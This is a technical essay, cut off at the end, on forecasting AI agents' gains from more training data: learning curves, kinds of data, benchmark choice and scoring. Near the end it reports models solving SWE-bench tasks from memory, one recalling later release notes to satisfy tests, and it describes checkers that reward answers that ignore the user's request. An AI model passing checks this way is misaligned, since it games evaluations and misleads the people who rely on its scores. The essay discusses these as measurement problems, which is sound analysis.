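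When the task was to predict which of two algorithms would do better at the larger size, choosing the current leader beat the fitted formula in about 75% of cases. That choice was still wrong more than 30% of the time when the measured part of the curve was short, because many curves cross. An agent developer who tests two data recipes on small subsets therefore has little reason to fit curves to decide between them, and can't be very confident in the current leader either.

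Kielhöfer got the best forecasts from completed curves on other datasets when the last measured size was less than about a fifth or a tenth of the target. The method finds the four most similar curves from the same algorithm, rescales them and averages their scores at the target size. Agent developers have few completed curves to use, and the published ones differ in model, teacher and scaffold.

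*Extrapolating Learning Curves* (Cazacu, 2025) repeated part of this work on LCDB 1.1. A four-parameter power law ranked best overall, ahead of two S-shaped or exponential formulas and a neural network trained to forecast curves, but the differences between the three formulas were not statistically significant. Each fit needed at least ten points, at least twice as many as a typical agent's curve has.

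The newest test concerns training curves rather than learning curves. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) forecast 682 real training runs, each from its first 20%. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On the smooth error curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 and the best language model 0.66. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.13 and 0.43, and no method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Giving the language model data from related runs cut its error on the smooth curves by 39%, which agrees with Kielhöfer's result that other curves help most when a run's own curve is short. The same approach, applied to the progress of individual AI research agents, did no better than repeating the last value.

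### A curve that beat the usual forecasts

Extrapolation can also be too cautious. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) describes RepoFactory, which turns software repositories into training environments where an agent must rebuild the whole project from a written specification. A teacher model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempted each task five times, and the researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on the better attempts. That model scored 23.8% on NL2Repo-Bench, a test of the same kind of work, without this training, 36.5% with 3,000 environments and 46.4% with 5,577.

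Suppose a team had seen only the scores at zero and 3,000 environments and wanted to predict the score at 5,577. Repeating the last score would have given 36.5%. Assuming that the gain grows with the square root of the data would have given 41.1%, as would a logarithmic curve shifted by 1,000 environments to include the zero point. The actual score was five points higher than these two formulas predict. Between 3,000 and 5,577 environments, the score rose by 11 points per doubling of the data, much faster than the 2.5 to 7 points between coding agents of earlier years on a different benchmark.

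The gain per environment fell slightly beyond 3,000 environments, although the researchers say that the gains became more pronounced. The first 3,000 environments added 4.2 points per thousand, and the next 2,577 added 3.8. Extending the earlier rate in a straight line would have forecast 47.4%, one point too high. The curve is nearly straight on an ordinary axis, so it bends upwards on a logarithmic one. It is well-behaved by the standard of LCDB.

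Part of the rise may also come from the training schedule. Three passes over the full set of 10,947 trajectories, in batches of 64, make about 510 updates. If the model with 3,000 environments had the same schedule and as many trajectories per environment, it received only about 280 updates, at a very low learning rate. It may have been undertrained, which would make the last stretch of the curve too steep.

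The paper reports "no evidence of saturation", and the scores support that, but they don't show what another doubling would bring. Doubling the data would take 11,154 environments, and RepoFactory has built 10,159. In 4,582 of those, none of the teacher's attempts passed the filters, so they contributed no training data and are probably harder. If all 10,159 could be used, extending the logarithmic line would give a score of 56%, and extending the straight line in the raw number would give 64%. The teacher itself scores 55.9%. A student can beat its teacher when it learns only from the teacher's successes, but a lead of eight points would be surprising, so the scores probably fall below the straight line before then.

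### What "no saturation" permits

The best argument for extending a rising curve far beyond the measured range comes from pretraining, where power laws have held over many orders of magnitude. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits a formula called Farseer to the prediction errors of small language models and uses it to forecast those of larger ones. For a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times larger than any in the fit, the forecast was off by 0.47%. Farseer's average forecast error over all test cases was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the older Chinchilla formula.

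*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) tests extrapolation by varying only the amount of data. Each step of pretraining normally uses new text, so a single run is close to a learning curve. The researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the first 120 billion tokens of training for a two-billion-parameter model and forecast its error at 200 billion. The forecast was close at three of four learning rates. It was poor at the lowest, where the model learned so slowly that its curve had not yet begun to settle.

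This record gives someone who reports no saturation a reasonable argument that more data will help. If error falls smoothly over a thousandfold increase in text, and more than 85% of the curves in LCDB 1.1 show no significant irregularity, then a curve that has risen at every doubling so far will probably rise at the next one too.

That supports the direction of the forecast more than its size. Pretraining forecasts are accurate because researchers work hard on them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested forecasts on a model with 268 million. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 training configurations per size. One appeared with 64, but it was accurate only with 256. Even then, they warn that extrapolating the error compounds small mistakes. They also limit their advice to research that improves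 the model while holding the data fixed. Collecting trajectories for an agent is research on data, which they expect to need other techniques.

Pretraining laws also predict error on the next token, while an agent's curve shows completed tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that fewer than half of such task scores follow a predictable line. Pretraining laws are also fitted over much longer ranges than agent curves. The comparison of power laws and broken laws for task accuracy used a 2,000-fold range of computation, or 11 doublings, to forecast 2.7 doublings ahead. In the same proportion, a team could extend a curve measured over two doublings by only half a doubling.

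Even if the curve continues without kinks or dips, forecasts become less reliable the further they extend past the data. In the constructed example, the four forecasts differed by at most about three points at one doubling past the data, and by up to 42 points at seven doublings past it.

If a learning curve shows no saturation, a team can roughly forecast the effect of the next doubling of its data, provided that it allows for noise and adds data of the same kind. Forecasts beyond that depend mostly on the choice of formula. Lucas and colleagues simulated buying data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each and raising the target by their safety margin. With three of the four formulas, they ended up with between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data on every task. When a team buys data in rounds, the first forecast only has to be good enough to choose the size of the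 next purchase.

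## Which kind of data is being added

Random subsets of a dataset contain roughly the same mix of data, so a learning curve through them forecasts the effect of adding more of that mix. Teams often add something different. The next batch may contain more attempts at tasks the agent has already trained on, new tasks in repositories already in the dataset, tasks in new repositories, or trajectories from a cheaper teacher model. Doubling the dataset can change the agent's score by a different amount depending on which of these is added.

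### What "twice the data" can mean

Suppose a team has 1,000 trajectories, one successful attempt at each of 1,000 tasks from ten repositories. It could collect a second successful attempt at every task, write 1,000 more tasks for the same ten repositories, or write 1,000 tasks for ten new ones. All three options appear as 2,000 trajectories on the horizontal axis of a learning curve.

A model learns different things from new attempts, new tasks and new environments. Another attempt at a task already in the training data shows a different way to reach the same goal. A new task in a known repository adds a new goal, but the code, tests and commands stay the same. A new repository changes all of these. An agent therefore has separate learning curves for attempts, tasks and environments, and a developer who wants to measure one has to hold the other two quantities fixed.

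A learning curve built from random subsets of this team's data would mostly show the effect of adding tasks. Even a random eighth of the collection, 125 trajectories, would almost certainly include all ten repositories. The number of tasks would grow eightfold along the curve while the number of repositories stayed at ten, so the curve could not show what an eleventh repository would add.

### Earlier results from games and robots

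Researchers who trained agents on video games faced this question before agents used language models. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates every level. Every agent got the same amount of play, spread over 100 to 16,000 levels depending on the agent. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to the sixteen games of the Procgen benchmark, where agents in some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

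*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports a similar result with physical robots. The researchers collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and separately varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations. Success in new places with new objects grew roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects. Further demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon stopped helping.

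These experiments tested agents on levels or in places that were new to them, so more varied training data could help. An agent that will only work in the ten repositories it trained on would benefit less from data from an eleventh.

### Separate curves in reinforcement learning

He and colleagues published the most detailed measurements for language model agents in October 2026. They trained their agents by reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters solved mathematics problems with a Python tool, and each environment was a different version of the tool server. The versions differ, for example, in whether they keep variables between calls and whether they offer one tool or three, and one cuts off printed output after 200 characters. Each problem could run on 41 versions on average, so the researchers could vary tasks and environments independently.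 Most coding data do not allow this, because each task belongs to one repository.

Their baseline had 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 attempts at each pairing of a task with an environment. They then varied one quantity at a time, from 8 to 256 environments, from 320 to 10,240 tasks, or from 1 to 32 attempts. Each series has six nested sizes, with three training runs at each size. They fitted

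$$L = -\log p, \qquad L(D) = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

Here *p* is the success rate on held-out tasks, *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *D* grows. The loss is 0 at 100% success, 0.69 at 50% and 1.39 at 25%. The formula is the power law with a floor, applied to the logarithm of the success rate instead of to the error rate, so its exponents are not comparable with those from error curves.

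| Quantity increased | Exponent α | Reducible loss removed by one doubling | Increase that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts per task and environment | 0.11 | 7% | 545 times |

Each of these percentages applies only to the part of the loss that depends on that quantity, so the gain also depends on how large that part is. He and colleagues add the parts together in one formula, and by its constants environments account for 0.35 of the loss at the baseline, attempts for 0.30 and tasks for only 0.05. Doubling the environments would reduce the loss by 0.086, doubling the attempts by 0.022 and doubling the tasks by 0.008. For an agent that succeeds 31% of the time, these are gains of about 2.8, 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points. Doubling attempts helps more than doubling tasks here, despite the smaller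 exponent for attempts, because the baseline has more than 10,000 tasks and only eight attempts at each pairing.

He and colleagues found the same order of exponents, with environments first and attempts last, in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain they tried. The domains include software repair, web browsing and using everyday apps. They claim "the ordering of their exponents, not their values". The values moved by up to 0.05 between model families, and the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08 when every run had the same computing budget.

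The paper's own success rates are a further reason for caution. In a preliminary experiment on the same model and domain, used to choose the baseline, going from 64 to 256 environments raised success from 28.1% to 31.2%. The slopes the paper reports for that range imply a rise to about 47%, and it does not explain the mismatch. In the same experiment, quadrupling the tasks to 10,240 added 3.0 points, and quadrupling the attempts from 4 to 16 added 2.4. Going by these figures alone, the three kinds of data helped about equally over the range tested.

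Another of their experiments needs no fitted formula. They kept compute, the number of tasks and the number of environments (64) the same, and changed how many different repositories, apps or websites the environments came from. The environments ranged from 64 variants of a single repository, with different test runners or editing tools, to eight variants of each of eight repositories.

| Sources × variants of each | Software repair | Apps | Websites |
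|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | not tested |

Each increase in the number of sources helped, but by less than the one before. The software agents were tested on SWE-bench Verified, whose repositories do not appear in the training data. A joint fit to these results gives an exponent of 0.44 for new sources and 0.28 for variants of the same source. The exponent for variants is about the same as the 0.24 to 0.27 for new tasks. The mathematics experiments had only one source, the Python tool server, so their exponent of 0.41 is for variants, not new sources. Changing only the random seed of an environment gave an exponent of 0.07, lower than the exponent for repeated attempts.

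He and colleagues also varied environments and tasks together and found that extra tasks added almost nothing when there were few environments. A flat curve for tasks can therefore mean either that the agent has learned all it can from tasks of that kind or that it has too few environments for new tasks to help. A team whose curve levels off after thousands of tasks in ten repositories would need to add repositories to find out which.

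How a team splits its compute budget can matter as much as the size of the budget. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the split that He and colleagues derived from their formula reached a 51.3% success rate, while spending nearly the whole budget on repeated attempts reached 42.9% with the same compute. At budgets up to an eighth of that size, the splits ended within about a percentage point of one another, so a small pilot might not reveal the difference.

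He et al. estimate that a generated environment costs about $4.10 and a generated task about $0.18. Since environment variants and tasks have similar exponents, they recommend tasks as the better value per dollar. But an exponent describes the gain from doubling the data, so the comparison should use the price of a doubling. At these prices, doubling a pool of 128 environments costs about $525, while doubling 10,240 tasks costs about $1,840. A team with many tasks and few environments could therefore get the same relative improvement for less money by adding environment variants.

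### Curves for terminal and tool-using agents

Other studies measured one or two of these curves, usually with less control. In *CLI-Gym*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair broken computer systems through the command line. They had an agent damage a working installation, for example by corrupting a system library, until some of its tests failed. Strong models then attempted the repair. This gave 1,655 tasks from 29 repositories and, after filtering, 291 successful trajectories.

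Two experiments trained a 32-billion-parameter model on trajectories and tested it on the 80 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.0. The first used growing portions of a set of 291 trajectories, and the gains levelled off beyond about 200. The second kept the number of trajectories at 100 but drew them from more and more repositories, and the score rose steadily.

The two results are compatible. A random 200 of the 291 trajectories probably cover nearly all 29 repositories, so the last 91 add tasks but hardly any new environments. The plateau is weak evidence on its own, though. Going from 200 to 291 trajectories is about half a doubling, which at five points per doubling would raise the score by 2.7 points, or about two tasks out of 80. The standard error of a single score near 39% on 80 tasks is 5.5 points, about twice that gain.

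The same study found a larger difference between kinds of data. Training on 48,000 trajectories of ordinary software repair raised the model's score from 10.3% to 22.1%. Training on the 291 command-line trajectories alone raised it to 32.4%, and training on both raised it to 38.9%. A learning curve for the software trajectories could have looked flat at 48,000, and it would not have shown that adding a few hundred trajectories of another kind would raise the score by 17 points.

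Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, extended the curve for environments much further. Each environment is a database with tools that read and change it. They trained agents with 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and averaged the scores over four parts of three tool-use benchmarks. The average rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, with large gains up to 500 and smaller ones after that.

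The 18.4% is the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's average score on those four tests, so the rise of 20 points includes gains that any set of environments would have brought. About half of the rise comes from one test, web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%. The changes in score between 500 and 1,978 environments are a better guide to what more environments would add. Dong and colleagues do not say whether they held the number of tasks fixed. If it grew along with the number of environments, the curve combines the effects of both.

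Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, report diminishing returns over a much shorter range. They trained models of three sizes on 50, 75 and 85 tool environments, and scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. A constant gain per doubling of environments would produce the same pattern. The first step is 0.58 of a doubling and the second is 0.18, so the second should add less than a third as much. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the later environments may overlap with earlier ones, but their data do not show this.

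Their comparison with other groups' environments is more informative. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on the same test after training on their 85 environments and 2,575 tasks. It scored 45.0% with another group's 191 environments and 11,572 tasks, and 40.8% with a third group's 526 environments and 3,315 tasks. Adding environments from the same collection helped, but the collection with the most environments produced the lowest score. Environments from different groups can differ in training value, so a curve measured on one group's environments is weak evidence of how much another's would help.

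### Where more attempts did as well as more tasks

In *Klear-AgentForge*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared adding more tasks with adding more trajectories per task for a coding agent that learned by imitation. They built one series of training sets with exactly one trajectory per task and another by drawing at random from a pool with several trajectories per task. The two series gave comparable results on SWE-bench Verified at every size, and the researchers concluded that more tasks and more trajectories per task help about equally. Pan and colleagues had seen much the same with their few hundred SWE-Gym trajectories.

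This seems to contradict the exponents of He and colleagues, but the two series in *Klear-AgentForge* differed less than you would expect from their names. The pool had about 66,000 trajectories for about 12,000 tasks. If the trajectories were spread evenly, a random 3,000 of them would cover about 2,700 tasks, compared with 3,000 in the other series. A random 12,000 would cover about 8,000 tasks, which is 0.6 of a doubling fewer than 12,000. At two to four points per doubling, the series should differ by a point or two at most. A cleaner test would compare 12,000 tasks attempted once with 2,400 tasks attempted five times.

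Repeated attempts at a task may also help in different ways in the two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, more attempts at the same task mainly give a better estimate of which actions lead to reward, which is how He and colleagues explain the low exponent. In supervised fine-tuning, each additional recording is a new text to imitate, with its own commands, mistakes and corrections. The value of a second recording probably depends on how much it differs from the first, so an exponent from reinforcement learning is a poor guide to a budget for teacher trajectories.

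### Trajectories from a weaker source

The source of new trajectories can matter even when the tasks stay the same. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of the SWE-Gym model's own successful trajectories to the 491 teacher trajectories, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%, or 20 fewer of the 300 tasks solved. The model had produced the new trajectories by attempting every SWE-Gym task six times. The drop is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

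The dataset had almost tripled in size. Extending the rising curve from the teacher trajectories would have predicted a clear gain, but performance fell. Every added trajectory had passed its tests, so checking for success was not enough to make the new data as useful as the old.

Training on the model's own trajectories sometimes helps. When Pan and colleagues used a different scaffold, which takes the model through fixed stages of locating and editing code, training on its own successful trajectories raised its score on the same benchmark to as much as 19.7%.

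He et al. kept the total amount of data fixed and raised the ratio of generated to real data until an agent's success dropped 5% below its level with real data alone. That happened at a ratio of about 9.4 for generated environments, 3.4 for generated tasks, and only 1.4 for trajectories sampled from the model itself. Their explanation is that an interpreter checks a generated environment every time the agent uses it, whereas nothing outside the model corrects the habits in its own trajectories. The SWE-Gym mixture had a ratio of 1.8, which is above the 1.4 limit for trajectories. The comparison is loose, because Pan et al. added to their teacher data instead of replacing part of it, and their score fell by much more than 5%.

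### The bias towards easy tasks

Most teams that fine-tune on trajectories keep only the successful ones, which come mostly from easy tasks. Lin and colleagues obtained 417 successful trajectories on 1,655 tasks, so at least 74% of their tasks produced no training data. They also discarded runs of fewer than 20 steps as too easy, so their data underrepresents both the hardest and the easiest tasks.

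In reinforcement learning, too, researchers may filter out tasks before training. Dong and colleagues kept a task only if an agent solved it in at least two of five tries. Wang and colleagues kept only coding tasks that a strong teacher had solved at least once, to make sure that the tasks were solvable and their test environments worked. As a result, their data contain no tasks the teacher couldn't solve, and a learning curve drawn from them cannot show what such tasks would add.

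The bias changes as a team collects more data. Suppose there are 1,000 easy tasks, which the teacher solves in 60% of attempts, and 1,000 hard tasks, which it solves in 5%. The team keeps one successful trajectory per task.

| Attempts per task | Total attempts | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Share of hard tasks in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 600 | 50 | 8% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 840 | 98 | 10% |
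| 4 | 8,000 | 974 | 185 | 16% |
| 8 | 16,000 | 999 | 337 | 25% |

Going from four attempts to eight doubles the cost but adds only about 176 trajectories to the existing 1,160, or 15%. About 150 of the new ones come from hard tasks, whereas five in six of the existing ones come from easy tasks. A curve through random subsets of the 1,160 trajectories forecasts the effect of adding more data with the existing mix of easy and hard tasks. The agent might learn more from the hard trajectories than the curve suggests, or it might learn less because they are long and full of lucky guesses.

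If the team instead keeps every success, the share of hard tasks stays at 8% however many attempts it runs. Doubling the attempts doubles the dataset, but mostly adds repeated solutions to easy tasks. Yang and colleagues capped the number of trajectories per task in SWE-smith to prevent this.

### What one curve says about another

A learning curve measured on random subsets can still help a team that plans to buy a different kind of data, if the team knows which way the forecast is likely to be wrong. If the team buys new repositories of the same quality, the curve probably underestimates the gain, because the subsets all contained nearly the same number of repositories. If it buys more attempts at the same tasks, the curve probably overestimates the gain, because the larger subsets also contained new tasks. The evidence for this overestimate is weaker, since extra attempts and new tasks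 helped about equally in the imitation studies. If the new trajectories come from a weaker model, the curve can't reliably predict even whether the score will rise.

A plateau with one kind of data is an even less reliable guide to other kinds. Lin and colleagues found that performance had plateaued with more trajectories but was still improving with more repositories. He and colleagues found that extra tasks helped little until there were enough environments. A team that finds a plateau can conclude that more of the same data will not help much, but not that its agent has enough data.

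A learning curve may also still be rising when the supply of new environments runs out. He and colleagues could build only 384 structurally different environments from their generator's parts, and they had at most eleven code repositories for their experiments on new sources. Extending such a curve to 1,000 environments assumes that someone can make 1,000 that differ from one another as much as the first few hundred did.

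A team can avoid much of this guesswork by buying a small sample first. If it has 5,000 old trajectories, it could buy 500 of the new kind, then train one model on 1,000 old trajectories and another on 500 old and 500 new. Because the two training sets are the same size, any difference in scores, apart from chance, comes from the kind of data. The effect is easier to see with 1,000 trajectories than with 5,000, because the new kind makes up half of the training set instead of a tenth. However, an agent trained on all the old data may already have learned most of what the new data would teach it, so a team that gets a good result should repeat the comparison at full size before placing a large order.

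## What the test score measures

Whatever kind of data a team adds, it judges the effect by a benchmark score. That score can justify buying the data only if the benchmark measures the abilities the team's users need. Two reasonable benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same agents.

### One set of agents, two curves

In *Agent-R²*, the study of office agents, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 trajectories and tested each version on GDPval and on 100 held-out tasks generated by their own data pipeline. Both tests award partial credit against a marking scheme.

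| Trajectories | Held-out synthetic tasks (0 to 1) | Gain per doubling | GDPval | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.254 | | 32.4 | |
| 1,000 | 0.486 | | 43.3 | |
| 2,000 | 0.507 | 2.1 points | 44.9 | 1.6 points |
| 4,000 | 0.617 | 11.0 points | 45.5 | 0.6 points |

Over the two doublings, the synthetic score rose by an average of 6.6 points per doubling (on a scale of 100) and the GDPval score by 1.1. If these average gains continued, the scores at 16,000 trajectories would be 75 on the synthetic tasks but only 48 on GDPval. The same models took both tests, so differences in training cannot explain why the gains differ. The synthetic test has 100 tasks, so chance may explain the uneven gains on that test, but probably not the whole 13-point rise. The last GDPval gain is no larger than the 0.3 to 0.7 points by which scores changed when a judge model graded the same work again.

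Pan and colleagues take the rising curve as a sign that the pipeline keeps producing useful training data as it grows, and the flat curve as a sign that they "do not overfit the benchmark".

A less favourable reading is that the synthetic test shares the training data's quirks. One model, Qwen3.6-Plus, wrote the instructions and marking schemes for both the training and test tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 then solved each task. If its solution missed an item on the marking scheme, the pipeline rewrote the item when it was unreasonable and otherwise had Claude revise the solution. The marking schemes therefore closely fit Claude's way of working, and a student model that imitates Claude's trajectories may score higher with every batch of training data, whether or not anyone else would prefer the results. Specialists in each field wrote the GDPval tasks, and extra trajectories had almost stopped improving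 scores on those.

On either reading, the agent keeps learning from the pipeline's data, but what it learns may not be useful elsewhere. GDPval had room to show further progress, since Claude Opus 4.5 scores 72.6 on it. About a fifth of GDPval's tasks ask for audio, video or other formats that the training data leave out, but even if those tasks gained nothing from the last doubling, the rest gained only 0.7 points. A flat curve is not good evidence against overfitting, because it would look the same if the training data did not transfer. The search for copied material is better evidence, as it found no GDPval file among the training attachments. A team in this position could have people outside the project write and mark a few dozen tasks, then test all four models on them.

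Coding agents show a similar split. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from resolved software issues, which it calls source tasks. One model planted new bugs in the repaired code, and a student model tried to fix them. A stronger teacher model demonstrated fixes for the bugs the student always failed, and the student then practised by reinforcement learning on the bugs it fixed only some of the time. *SWE-growth* tested the student on SWE-bench Pro (731 public tasks), a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks unlike those in training.

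With 101, 400 and 1,000 source tasks, the student scored 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a gain of 0.4 points per doubling. On TerminalBench it scored 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%. Neither trend is firm, because a similar model's scores in the same study varied between test runs by a standard deviation of 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro and 2.2 on TerminalBench. The larger pools also supported more rounds of training, so the amount of training grew along with the number of source tasks.

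In a control experiment in the same study, the student imitated a teacher on far more data, 6,805 tasks in all. This raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 27.7% to 30.8%, while its TerminalBench score went from 11.0% to 9.8%. The drop is within the noise, but there is no sign of a gain. A team that tested only on SWE-bench Pro would have concluded that the data helped, but users who work at the command line would have noticed no improvement.

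### How all-or-nothing scoring bends a curve

Most coding benchmarks give no partial credit, so a fix that passes nine of the ten required tests scores the same as no fix. This can change the shape of a learning curve even when the agent learns at a steady pace.

Suppose a task takes *L* steps, the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability *e*, and a single mistake fails the task. The success rate is then

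$$S = (1-e)^L$$

Suppose also that *e* halves each time the training data quadruples, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor. The table shows this agent's results on a 10-step task and a 50-step task. The last column shows partial credit on the 50-step task, measured as the average share of steps the agent completes before its first mistake.

| Trajectories | Error per step | Success, 10 steps | Success, 50 steps | Partial credit, 50 steps |
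|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 16% | 17% | 0.02% | 10% |
| 500 | 8% | 43% | 1.5% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 66% | 13% | 42% |
| 8,000 | 2% | 82% | 36% | 62% |
| 32,000 | 1% | 90% | 61% | 78% |
| 128,000 | 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 88% |

The agent's error falls at the same rate throughout the table. But its score on the 50-step task seems flat up to 500 trajectories, rises by more than 20 points with each fourfold increase between 2,000 and 32,000, and then begins to level off. A log-linear fit to the first two points predicts 6% at 32,000 trajectories, where the agent reaches 61%. A fit to the points at 2,000 and 8,000 predicts 107% at 512,000, where the agent would reach 88%.

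On the 10-step task, the same agent shows diminishing returns from the start. Two benchmarks that differ only in task length can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the value of the same data. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*). That length is 34 steps at an error of 2% per step, 69 steps at 1% and 138 steps at 0.5%. Each halving of the error roughly doubles the length but would barely raise the score on short tasks.

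The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. Real agents break all three assumptions. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy fell as the turns went by, partly because earlier mistakes in the context led the models to make more. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

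Agents also recover from mistakes. On GDPval, the *Agent-R²* model after supervised fine-tuning averaged 39 tool steps per task and got an error on 16 of them, yet it delivered a file on 78% of tasks. The error in the table must therefore be a mistake that the agent never repairs, which is much rarer than a failed command. The leap comes later if accuracy falls over a long task, and earlier if the agent can repair its mistakes. A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks also spreads the leap out, because the leap comes at a different point for each task length.

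The idea that scoring can create an apparent leap comes from a debate about model size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) tested models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. When only exactly correct answers counted, the larger models seemed to gain the skill suddenly. When the score measured how much of each answer was wrong, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. Additional test questions also showed that the small models performed above chance, at rates too low for the original test to detect.

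Other researchers have found sudden improvements that remain when the scoring changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported three language tasks that showed sudden improvement under every available measure, including several that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on multiple-choice exams with the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the sudden rise remained. Scoring can therefore explain some plateaus but not all of them, and a team can't tell from a flat success rate whether scoring is the cause.

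### Partial credit and prediction error

A team can get a smoother curve by scoring parts of tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It uses an average of 27 checkpoints per task because pass/fail scoring cannot distinguish an agent that achieves nothing from one that does most of the work and misses a final check. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. On the longest tasks, completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

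A learning curve based on such partial scores would show progress where a pass/fail curve is flat, but it would also count progress that users may not value. For example, one *OSWorld 2.0* task is to submit an expense claim, and a user whose claim is four fifths complete still isn't reimbursed. An agent can also get credit without doing what the user asked. The researchers give the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that looks only at the stops would also reward a driving route.

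The choice of score can change which model ranks first. On *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, an Opus model completed the most multi-turn tasks in full, but a Gemini model had the highest average reward under one of the two judge models, 0.571 against 0.566 for the runner-up. That margin is too small to mean much, but neighbouring points on a learning curve are often just as close, so their order could also depend on the score used.

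Prediction error is smoother still. A developer can hold back some of the teacher's trajectories from training and measure how badly the model predicts the teacher's next token in them. This measure, called validation loss, needs no environment and averages over so many tokens that it barely varies by chance. However, it tests the model only in situations that the teacher got into, whereas a working agent has to deal with the results of its own actions.

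Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the effect of this omission on a task in which a robot arm picks up a ball and drops it in a basket. He trained four kinds of model on nested subsets of 12 to 200 human demonstrations, scored them on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 trials on the real arm. In addition to each model's own loss, he measured the error in the actions it produced, which put the models on a common scale.

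More demonstrations lowered the action error and raised the success rate for every model. But the action error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and it did not predict success at all among models trained on the same demonstrations. Across different kinds of model, a lower action error went with a lower success rate, and the kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

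The main cause of failure was an arm that never moved from its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the human in them always moved. Many recordings began with a pause before the first movement, and holding still was correct in those frames. Removing the pauses from the training data raised one model's success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, while its scores on held-out data got slightly worse.

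For two of the four kinds of model, loss also rose during training to between two and five times its early value, even as the quality of their actions stayed level or improved. A developer who stopped training at the lowest loss would have stopped a tenth of the way through the run. Kopiczko and colleagues saw accuracy improve while loss rose in their reasoning models too.

Cowling's results come from one task on one arm, with about ten trials for most of the trained models, and the room was dimmer during the trials than during the demonstrations. But held-out data can also miss failures in language-model agents. Before training, the smaller SWE-Gym model often submitted no edit. A held-out set of successful coding trajectories cannot contain that failure, because solving the task requires an edit.

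Prediction error can still show whether a model is learning from more data, as it clearly did in Cowling's experiment for each larger set of demonstrations. If an agent's success rate is stuck near zero while its partial credit rises or its prediction error falls, a team has a reason to try more data before giving up. But the team can't tell from either measure what success rate the extra data will bring.

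### Tests that have worn out

Even the right kind of test can contain faulty tasks, or tasks whose answers the model has already seen. SWE-bench Verified, the test behind most of the coding curves in earlier sections, has both defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, usually tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests require a detail that the task description never mentions, such as a particular function name, and others check for extra features that it leaves out.

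OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. The models had evidently seen these tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the release notes of a later version of the software, which gave the parameter name that the tests required.

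The two defects distort a learning curve in different ways. Let *f* be the share of tasks whose tests reject every fair solution, *c* the share that the model solves from memory, and *q* its true success rate on the rest. If no task has both defects, the measured score is

$$S = c + (1 - c - f)\,q$$

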